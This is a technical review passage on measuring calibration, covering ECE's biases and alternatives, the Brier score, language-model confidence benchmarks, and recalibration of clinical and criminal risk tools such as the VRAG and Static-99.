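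Papers also use the abbreviation ECE for different formulas. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) weights each bin by its width instead of its number of people, so a range with hardly any predictions can count as much as one with many.

When nearly all the gaps between predicted and observed risk are in the same direction, ECE adds little to a comparison of expected and observed events. The Zurich norms averaged 18.7 points above the overall reoffending rate, almost exactly the ECE. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, Van Calster and colleagues report an ECE of 0.091, and its average prediction was 9.0 points below the malignancy rate. ECE also omits the direction of the error, so the two values do not show that the Zurich norms overestimated risk and ADNEX underestimated it.

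### Event probabilities and top answers

Many machine-learning models choose among several answers instead of predicting the probability of one event. An image classifier might give a picture a probability of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) describes top-class ECE as perhaps the most common extension of ECE to such models. It keeps only the highest probability, here 0.6, and codes the outcome as 1 if the top answer is right and 0 otherwise. The highest probability is called the model's "confidence", and it should match the model's accuracy, so that answers given with 0.6 confidence are right 60% of the time.

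Top-class ECE can hide serious errors in a model of a single event. For example, a model might give half of the patients a risk of 10% when their true rate is 20%, and the other half a risk of 90% when their true rate is 100%. It underestimates everyone's risk by 10 points, so the ECE for the event is 0.10. For the low-risk patients, the top answer is "no event", with a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%. For the high-risk patients, it is "event", with a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 100%. All the patients fall in the same bin, where the average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the top-class ECE is zero. The errors cannot cancel out in this way if every prediction is below 50%, and the two versions of ECE then agree as long as their bins correspond.

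The word "overconfident" can mislead in the same way. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as overconfident when the answer to which it gives the highest probability is less likely than predicted. If a model predicts a 20% risk of cancer when the true rate is 10%, that answer is "no cancer", and the model gives it 80% instead of 90%. The model is underconfident by this definition, although a doctor would say that it overestimates the risk.

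### Errors that cancel and errors that are only noise

Opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose half the people in a bin have a predicted risk of 0.2 and an observed rate of 0.4, and the other half have a predicted risk of 0.4 and an observed rate of 0.2. The average prediction and the overall observed rate are both 0.3, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. Wide bins make this more likely. With a single bin, ECE is the difference between the average prediction and the event rate, and the heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested would look almost perfect despite its errors at high predictions. With unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it.

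Narrow bins have the opposite problem. In a bin of 100 people whose true risk is 50%, the observed proportion has a standard deviation of 5 points. It will rarely be exactly 50%, and ECE counts deviations in both directions as error. The average deviation for a perfectly calibrated model is approximately

√(2p(1 − p) / (πnₖ))

or 0.04 with p = 0.5 and nₖ = 100. A model without any calibration error would thus get an ECE of about 0.04 if all its bins looked like this one. Halving the figure takes four times as many people per bin.

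A larger sample does not help if the analyst uses it to make more bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the metric's expected value hits a "noise floor" when the bins get narrower but the number of people in each does not grow. With predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 100 people per bin, their formula for the squared version gives a limit of 1/600, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 4 percentage points.

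The effect is large at the sample sizes of ordinary validation studies. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each and found an average ECE of 0.033 for the model that had generated the outcomes. For the 206 men in the Zurich sample, the formula above gives an expected ECE of about 0.06 even if every norm had been exactly right. The VRAG's actual ECE of 0.19 is far higher, so the conclusion about it still holds, but a tool with an ECE of 0.07 in the same sample could be perfectly calibrated.

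Noise also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its ECE fell to 0.017, which is below its own bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050. This happens because each bootstrap sample adds chance variation to what is already in the data, and ECE counts the added variation as error.

Roelofs and colleagues measured these biases under realistic conditions. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers, fitted a mathematical curve to the distribution of each model's confidence and another to its calibration, and generated artificial samples from the curves. Because they knew the true calibration error of each artificial model, they could see how far each estimator was off on average. They found that:

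- The standard ECE was biased, and most strongly for perfectly calibrated models. A comparison of two good models is therefore largely a comparison of noise.
- Bins with equal numbers of cases ("equal-mass" bins) gave less bias than bins of equal width for every binned estimator. Image classifiers are often very confident, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave the others almost empty.
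- The best number of bins grew with the sample size. No single number was best for all samples.
- Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10% before the estimators detected it reliably.

They also proposed an estimator that starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the observed rates keep rising from bin to bin. When they used it to choose among three recalibration methods, they got the best one for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three using the standard ECE. The comparison somewhat favors the new estimator, because the estimator assumes that observed rates rise with predictions and all the curves behind the "true" errors had that property. Ten classifiers is also a small sample. The advantage of equal-mass bins is better supported, since it held for all the binned estimators and all three image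 collections.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that an analyst can "fudge results" this way, deliberately or not. They say this is a particular problem when a regulator needs a universal standard.

### Sudden jumps and uninformative forecasts

Even with unlimited data and no bins, a small change in predictions can cause a large change in ECE. Chidambaram and colleagues give an example in which half of the cases always have the event and the other half never do. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, so its ECE is zero. If the predictions shift slightly in the right direction, to 0.51 for the cases that have the event and 0.49 for those that do not, the ECE jumps to 0.49, because the event rate is 100% in the first group and zero in the second. Yet the shift makes the model much more informative, raising its AUC from 0.5 to 1.

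Whether the binned version shows the jump depends on where the bin edges fall. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE of 0.49. With fifteen equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin, which runs from 0.467 to 0.533, and the ECE stays at zero.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real models. Chidambaram and colleagues suspect that it is rare, because noise in the data and training keeps models away from the exact points where ECE jumps. To test this, they added random noise to the predictions on the log-odds scale, which smooths out the jumps, and compared the result with ordinary binned ECE for a range of classifiers on three standard image datasets. The two were nearly identical. This is good evidence that published ECEs for image classifiers are not fragile in this way. It is weaker evidence about points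 checklists, which give the same probability to many different people. In the simplest setting that Chidambaram and colleagues analyze, with a finite number of distinct cases, jumps can occur only where different cases share a prediction.

The example also shows that a useless forecast can have a perfect ECE. Forecasting 49% for every woman in the ADNEX study would give an ECE of zero, compared with 0.091 for the real model. In small samples, a forecaster who knew every patient's true risk could even get a better ECE by reporting the event rate for everyone instead. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the event rate was 30.4%. A constant forecast of 30.4% puts all 1,000 people in one bin, so its average ECE would be about 0.012, against 0.033 for the correct model. Theorists call a measure "truthful" if misreporting never improves a forecaster's expected score, and *A Perfectly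 Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proposes one.

### Better estimates of the same quantity

One group of remedies keeps the definition of ECE and tries to estimate it more accurately. Debiasing estimates how much of each bin's squared gap is due to chance, ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1), and subtracts it. For the VRAG this lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.22 to 0.20, another sign that noise explains little of the result. The method takes little computation, but it works only for squared gaps, not for the absolute gaps of the usual ECE, and it can produce a negative total. It also fails when a bin contains a single case, because the denominator is zero. *h-calibration* (2025) therefore applies it only to equal-mass bins.

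Kernel methods replace bins with a moving weighted average. Like the loess smoother for calibration curves, they depend on the width of the neighborhood, and a poor choice can make the estimate worse. The kernel estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the smallest bias of all the estimators for perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest for realistic ones. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE chooses the width automatically.

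V-ECE, which Berta and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses neither bins nor kernels in its standard form. For the probability of a single event, it works as follows:

1. Split the validation sample into five parts.
2. On four of them, train a second model to predict the outcome from the first model's predictions. The second model learns where the predictions are too high and where they are too low.
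3. For each person in the fifth part, compute Y − p if the second model considers the prediction p too low, and p − Y if it considers p too high.
4. Average these differences, and repeat until each part has been the fifth.

If the original model is perfectly calibrated, the differences average out to zero whichever side the second model predicts. If it is miscalibrated, predicting the wrong side lowers the average. The estimate's expected value therefore never exceeds the true calibration error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to be too high. The second model only needs to learn the direction of each error, which is easier than learning its size.

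Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with 16 other estimators on 176 classifiers of a single event, with test samples of 915 to 10,177 cases. To know the true error, they used another model to learn each classifier's calibration curve from real outcomes, then generated new outcomes from that curve. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases were too high in 69% to 98% of the trials. Versions of V-ECE were too high in 13% to 34%, and the standard version typically recovered 84% of the true error. But in overall accuracy it was statistically tied with plain ECE on 15 equal-mass bins, and estimators of the older type were better at ranking models by calibration. V-ECE was clearly better only when there were more than two classes. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop. For a typical risk tool, then, equal-mass bins provide most of the benefit with almost no computation.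 Most of the classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and none of the test samples was as small as the one from Zurich.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that, without assumptions about the shape of the calibration curve, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the root-mean-square version of ECE from a finite sample. The event rate at a prediction of 0.312 could in principle be quite different from the rate at 0.313, and few samples contain enough people at either value to estimate the rates.

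### Measures that replace ECE

Because of this limit, some theorists have abandoned the definition of ECE. In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues proposed the distance from calibration, which measures how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. In the example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, moving every prediction to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.01. This distance does not jump when predictions change slightly, and a sample of reasonable size is enough to estimate it.

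A small distance from calibration does not protect decision-makers. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat all the cases with a prediction of 0.49, none of whom will have the event. The doctor could have seen the problem from the ECE of 0.49. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe this as a conflict between two requirements. ECE is "actionable", because a low value guarantees that acting on the predictions loses little, but it isn't "testable", because in many practical cases nobody can estimate it from data. The distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. Rossellini and colleagues propose the Cutoff Calibration Error, which measures calibration over whole intervals of predictions, and show that it meets both requirements. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full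 Swap Regret* (2026) introduces another measure with both properties, under a stricter standard for decisions. Its guarantee holds if decision-makers first pass the predictions through a simple response function instead of acting on them directly.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues developed a more practical alternative that also works with intervals. The analyst sorts people by predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by n. The measure is the difference between the running total's highest and lowest points. It equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of predictions, and the analyst doesn't have to choose bins or widths.

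With the men in each bin counted as a block, the VRAG's running total rises to 0.001 and then falls to −0.187, a range of 0.188. Under perfect calibration, the expected range is about 1.6 × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n, or 0.05 in Zurich. This gives the measure a baseline for noise, which ECE lacks. Its weakness is that it does not sum separate errors. In the earlier example of a bin with predictions of 0.2 and 0.4, every prediction was off by 20 points, but the measure gives 0.10, which is better than zero but half the average error.

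These proposals have hardly changed practice so far. *h-calibration* still called ECE the most popular metric in June 2025, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* described it in November 2026 as the metric that scientific publications usually report. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses binned ECE while warning that opposite errors can cancel out within a bin. This evidence comes from individual papers, and a systematic count might look different. Chidambaram and colleagues attribute ECE's persistence to habit, its place in standard software, and the small difference that smoothing made in their own results. Some papers now go beyond a single ECE value. *h-calibration* reports equal-width, equal-mass, debiased and other versions side by side, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes five indices, including separate ones for over- and underconfidence.

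### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score avoids bins altogether by comparing each prediction directly with the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. If a patient's true risk is 30%, a prediction of q has an expected score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q². This is lowest at q = 0.3, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.30 at q = 0. A score based on absolute instead of squared differences would not have this property. Its expected value would be 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, which is lowest at q = 0, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by predicting no risk. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a model that exaggerated its predictions had a lower mean absolute error (0.282) than the correct model (0.354).

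A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper. For a predicted probability p, the log loss is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, so a wrong forecast made with complete certainty has an infinite log loss. The VRAG's norm for bin 9 is 100%, but four of the seven men in that bin in Zurich did not reoffend, so its log loss there is infinite. Van Calster and colleagues also classify ECE as strictly proper, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a constant forecast at the base rate has a perfect ECE. Their simulation did not include such a forecast.

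If everyone in a bin has the same prediction, as with the VRAG, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − ȳₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/n) ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, the square of the root-mean-square ECE. The second part depends only on how well the bins separate people who have the event from those who don't. It is zero if every bin has an event rate of 0 or 100%, and largest if all the bins have the same rate. This split is named after Frederick Sanders, and Berta and colleagues note that every proper scoring rule allows a similar one. When predictions vary within a bin, the two parts don't quite add up to the score.

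For the VRAG, the calculation is 0.047 + 0.133 = 0.179. Rossegger and colleagues reported the total as 0.18 and took it as a sign of good overall performance, although they judged the calibration to be poor. The scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible), but it is misleading when events are uncommon, because predicting the base rate for everyone then gives a low score. That score is base rate × (1 − base rate), which is 0.25 for an event that happens to half the people and 0.01 for one that happens to 1%. In Zurich, 18% of the men reoffended, so predicting 18% for everyone would have scored 0.147, better than the VRAG.

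Nobody knew that rate in advance, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the VRAG. A fairer baseline is the overall rate in its Canadian development sample, 31%, which was available from the start. Forecasting 31% for everyone would have scored 0.164 in Zurich, still better than the VRAG's score.

Replacing the norms with the observed rates would remove the calibration part of the score and leave 0.133, which is 0.015 better than forecasting 18% for every man. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the observed rates come from the same 206 men. The VRAG therefore sorted the men usefully, as its AUC of 0.72 suggests, but errors in the norms added 0.047 to the score, about three times the 0.015 that the sorting removed.

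The scaled Brier score makes the comparison with the base rate automatic:

Scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of the base-rate forecast

On the scaled Brier score, a perfect model scores 1, the base-rate forecast scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The VRAG scored −0.21 in Zurich. ADNEX had an unscaled Brier score of 0.133, fairly close to the VRAG's 0.179, but about half of the women had a malignant tumor, so its scaled score was 0.47, which recalibration raised to 0.53. Because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, it is better suited to comparing models on the same data than to diagnosing a single model.

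### ECE beside the calibration curve

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their assessment of these measures for STRATOS, an international initiative that develops statistical guidance for observational research. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four items as essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event.

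In a preprint, Van Calster and colleagues rate ECE and the integrated calibration index (ICI) as "not inadvisable, but not essential either", because a single number conceals the nature and direction of miscalibration. They consider the calibration plot by far the most insightful way to assess calibration, especially when it shows a smoothed curve instead of grouped data. For external validation, they strongly recommend the plot, with confidence intervals or another indication of uncertainty.

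## Measuring the calibration of language models

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions by writing text. If asked for the capital of Australia, it may write "Canberra" without giving a probability, so researchers have to obtain one before they can measure calibration. The event being predicted is usually "this answer is correct", which depends on the model's own output, unlike whether a patient has a heart attack. Two models that take the same test can therefore have different base rates, namely their accuracies. As with image classifiers, researchers call the predicted probability of being correct the model's confidence.

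Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives a confidence of 90% each time, and gets 60 right. The expected number of correct answers is 90, so the E/O ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. All the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 50% to 69%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The Brier score is the average of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one, which comes to 0.33.

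If the model had given every answer 60% confidence, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.24, but its AUC would still have been 0.5. A more useful model might give 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 30% to the other 50, 15 of them right. This model also gets 60 answers right and has an ECE of zero, but its AUC is 0.81 and its Brier score is 0.15.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

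A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the T tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The probability a language model gives an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.87 here. Both numbers measure how likely the model is to write those exact words, not how likely the words are to be true. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability of one correct answer between them. Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this problem because the answer is a single letter. Even there, Sanz-Guerrero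 and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the measured confidence depends on choices such as which tokens the analyst counts as the answer. Many companies also don't give outsiders their models' token probabilities.

The analyst can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ended each test question with a request for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a setup in which the model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence that depends on both. The wording of the request can change the number, and some models use only part of the scale. In *ConfidenceBench*,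 nearly all the probabilities from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

An analyst can estimate a model's confidence without token probabilities or a confidence level stated by the model by asking the same question repeatedly, say 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If 14 of the 20 answers are the same, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This measures consistency, so a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time and get a confidence of 100% for a wrong answer. The method also requires 20 runs per question, and with free text someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

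*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was phrased. Repeating a question in the same words can make such a model seem more confident than it is, and varying the wording across runs guards against this.

A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, so a calibration result means little unless the researchers name the signal they used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that users see the generated text but not the token probabilities. Users therefore rely on the confidence that the text states outright or conveys by hedging.

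### Benchmarks that report calibration

The best-known benchmark with a calibration error beside accuracy is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. The model states a confidence with each answer, and a second model compares the answer with the key. The calibration error is the root-mean-square version of ECE. In late 2026 the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had 55 entries and gave a calibration error for all but two. These are nine of them:

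| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
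| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The last column is the sum of the accuracy and the calibration error. This is an upper limit on average confidence, because a root-mean-square gap can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The limit varies between 81% and 97%, with no clear trend from the weakest models to the strongest. If the true averages are close to the limit, these models state roughly the same confidence whether they get 5% or 45% of the answers right, and the stronger ones have lower calibration errors mainly because they are right more often. At least one model on the leaderboard had a lower average confidence, at most 67%, with an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20 points.

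The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. A perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, and an exam containing only the questions it got wrong would show a calibration error of 90 points. The effect should be strongest for the models used to filter the questions and weaker for later ones. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the result, since a confident correct answer then counts as a confident error. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

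*ConfidenceBench* uses 200 multiple-choice questions, which are kept private so that they can't end up in training data. They cover physical scenarios, exact calculations, word-for-word recall from books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average Brier score, 0.103. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

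ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the answers right and the volunteer 70.5%. Constant forecasts at those rates would have scored 0.143 and 0.208, so the scaled Brier score is about 0.28 for the model and 0.50 for the volunteer. By this standard the volunteer's probabilities were considerably more informative, although one person is thin evidence and web searches probably settled some of the questions.

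The benchmark also reports the average confidence minus the accuracy, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model with its reasoning mode on had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46 points. Scale Labs describes the errors of current models on that exam as systematic overconfidence. A calibration result for a language model therefore applies to a particular set of questions and way of asking them, just as a result for a risk tool applies to a particular population.

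Researchers have begun to ask models for probabilities in research mathematics too. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) has 398 proof challenges from theoretical computer science and compares the confidence a model states while writing a proof with an external verifier's verdict. It uses the same error formula as Humanity's Last Exam, with bins of 40 proofs. If half the proofs in each bin were acceptable, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an error of about 8 percentage points by chance.

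For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model assigned a probability to each, then worked on the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714, but the AUC does not measure calibration.

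### Training on human feedback

Developers train language models in stages. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then uses examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the responses that human raters prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented the effect of RLHF on calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary of the evidence since then, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the later stages make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

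Tuned models seem to be worse calibrated than base models because of their training, rather than because they take part in a conversation instead of continuing a text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked both kinds of model for their confidence in three ways, and the tuned models were significantly worse calibrated with or without the chat format. The paper also showed models a question with a possible answer, either as the model's own message or as the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Tuned models gave the same answer a higher probability when it appeared as their own. Stated confidence normally refers to the model's own answer, so this bias affects most of the measurements above.

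RLHF damages some measures of a model's confidence more than others. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which models trained with RLHF stated confidences that were more reliable than their token probabilities. Not all reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compared the calibration of stated confidence across types of training. Calibration was worse in models fine-tuned on examples of step-by-step reasoning than in instruction-tuned models, and partly recovered in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, was better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

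### Calibration and the hallucination rate

Some benchmarks publish a "hallucination rate", which is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. The model in the example at the start of this section answered all 100 questions and got 40 wrong, so its rate is 40 out of 40, or 100%. Lowering its confidence to 60% on every answer would make it calibrated but leave its hallucination rate at 100%.

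If the model instead declined 30 of the 40 questions it got wrong, the hallucination rate would drop to 25%. It would be right on 60 of its 70 remaining answers, or 86%, which is close to the stated 90%. Calibration would seem to improve, even though the model's confidence in its answers had not changed, because the sample would exclude most of the questions it couldn't answer. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

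*Humanity's Last Exam* interprets high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right.

### What system cards contain

When developers release a model, they usually publish a technical report or "system card" with test results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed these documents for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine documents included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The researchers describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

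Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a section on factual hallucinations that sorts answers to a closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, into correct, incorrect and abstained. It then subtracts the incorrect share from the correct share, which gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57. Under this rule, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas under plain accuracy a guess can never lower the score. But many combinations give 0.57, such as 70% correct with 13% incorrect, or 78.5% correct with 21.5% incorrect, and even knowing the combination would not show how confident the model was. The card's section on Humanity's Last Exam gives accuracy at several levels of reasoning effort and cost. Neither section reports a calibration error, although the exam's own leaderboard lists one for nearly every model.

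Developers also use "calibrated" more loosely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's card for the next version, which calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The phrase means that the model overestimated how original its ideas were in an exercise where teams of experts worked with it. This is a judgment about the model's reports and involves no comparison of probabilities with outcomes.

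## Why calibration fails in new places and groups, and when to recalibrate

When another hospital or parole board adopts a model, the formula stays the same, but the people and the way staff measure them may differ. The calibration intercept and slope can help identify what has changed, because some causes shift the whole calibration curve and others flatten it.

### Causes and the patterns they leave

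The base rate often differs between places. University hospitals, for example, may treat more patients with the event than regional hospitals do, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. Suppose researchers develop a model in a hospital where 30% of patients have a disease, and a clinic where only 10% have it starts to use the model. If the sick patients are alike in both places, and the healthy ones are too, Bayes' theorem implies that every patient's odds change by the same factor, the ratio of the two base-rate odds:

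(0.10/0.90) / (0.30/0.70) = 0.26

For a patient with a predicted risk of 40%, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.26 gives odds of 0.17, which is a risk of 15%. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds ln(0.26), or −1.35, to every prediction. The calibration intercept in the clinic would therefore be −1.35, the slope would still be 1, and the whole curve would lie below the diagonal.

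A different base rate does not always shift the curve. If the clinic sees less disease only because its patients are younger, and the model includes age, the predictions will already be lower there. The curve shifts when the difference comes from something the model leaves out. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, give the example of CHARGE-AF, a model for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Its developers used a low-risk community sample, and it was poorly calibrated for stroke patients at an academic hospital, whose underlying risk was higher.

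Overfitting flattens the calibration curve even when the population stays the same, so internal validation can detect it. If the calibration slope is 0.95 in bootstrap samples from the development data and 0.65 at another hospital, overfitting explains only a small part of the shortfall from the ideal slope of 1.

A change in measurement can shift the calibration curve or flatten it. If a new laboratory kit reads a blood marker five units too high for everyone, each patient's predicted log-odds rise by five times the marker's coefficient, and the curve shifts. If the kit is right on average but noisier, some high readings are due to chance, and the curve flattens. A problem with a single predictor may hardly affect the calibration intercept or slope. Swaminathan and colleagues cite research on prostate biopsies in which family history predicted prostate cancer more strongly in some settings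 than in others. Research staff record almost any case in the family, whereas clinicians tend to note only remarkable ones, such as an aggressive cancer in a young close relative. A model built on research data will therefore underestimate the risk of clinic patients with a recorded family history, even if its predictions are right on average.

New treatments also produce both patterns. A treatment that halves everyone's odds of the outcome shifts the whole curve, while one that doctors reserve for high-risk patients lowers only its right-hand end. Other changes over time can have the opposite effect. European fertility clinics now transfer fewer embryos at once and are better at freezing the rest, which may change the calibration of older models that predict IVF success.

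Some models are poorly calibrated even in the data used to build them. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six predictors each time. All five models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. Ordinary logistic regression and a neural network were well calibrated, but a random forest overestimated risk in parts of the range and a support vector machine underestimated it. The researchers had tuned the models to maximize the AUC, which does not measure calibration. The random forest's probability was also the share of its decision trees that voted for a clot, which need not match the event rate.

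### Chest pain patients in Innsbruck

It can be hard to identify why a model is poorly calibrated, as with the coronary artery disease model that researchers tested in Innsbruck. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients with stable chest pain at 18 European and American centers. In Innsbruck, the model had a calibration intercept of −1.04, a calibration slope of 0.63 and an AUC of 0.69.

If the only difference had been Innsbruck's higher base rate (44% against 31%), the formula above would give an odds factor of 1.75 and an intercept of +0.56, meaning that the model underestimated risk. Instead, the actual odds were on average about a third of the predicted odds, so some other difference must have had a strong opposite effect.

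Overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause. About 1,760 of the development patients had the disease, which is enough for a model with a moderate number of predictors. Overfitting also mainly affects the spread of the predictions, not their overall level. A systematic review, *Diagnostic models of the pre-test probability of stable coronary artery disease*, lists three models from a development sample of exactly the same size, with AUCs of 0.77, 0.79 and 0.88. The Innsbruck model is probably one of these, in which case its AUC fell by at least 0.08.

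The lower AUC and low slope suggest that the predictors were less informative in Innsbruck. Selective referral is one possible reason. If patients with few risk factors were referred to the hospital only when something else worried their doctor, their actual risk would be higher than the model predicted. This would help explain the slope but not the overestimation, and Van Calster and colleagues do not identify a cause for either.

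### The Static-99 in the field

The Static-99 and its revision, the Static-99R, are ten-item checklists covering a man's age, criminal record and victims. Each total score has a published norm for new sexual offenses. Field studies test the scores that prison or probation staff assign in their daily work. A review by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, gives E/O ratios from two of these studies. The ratio was 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.07) for men in Texas (Boccaccini, Rice and colleagues, 2017) and 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96) in California (Hanson, Lunetta and colleagues, 2014).

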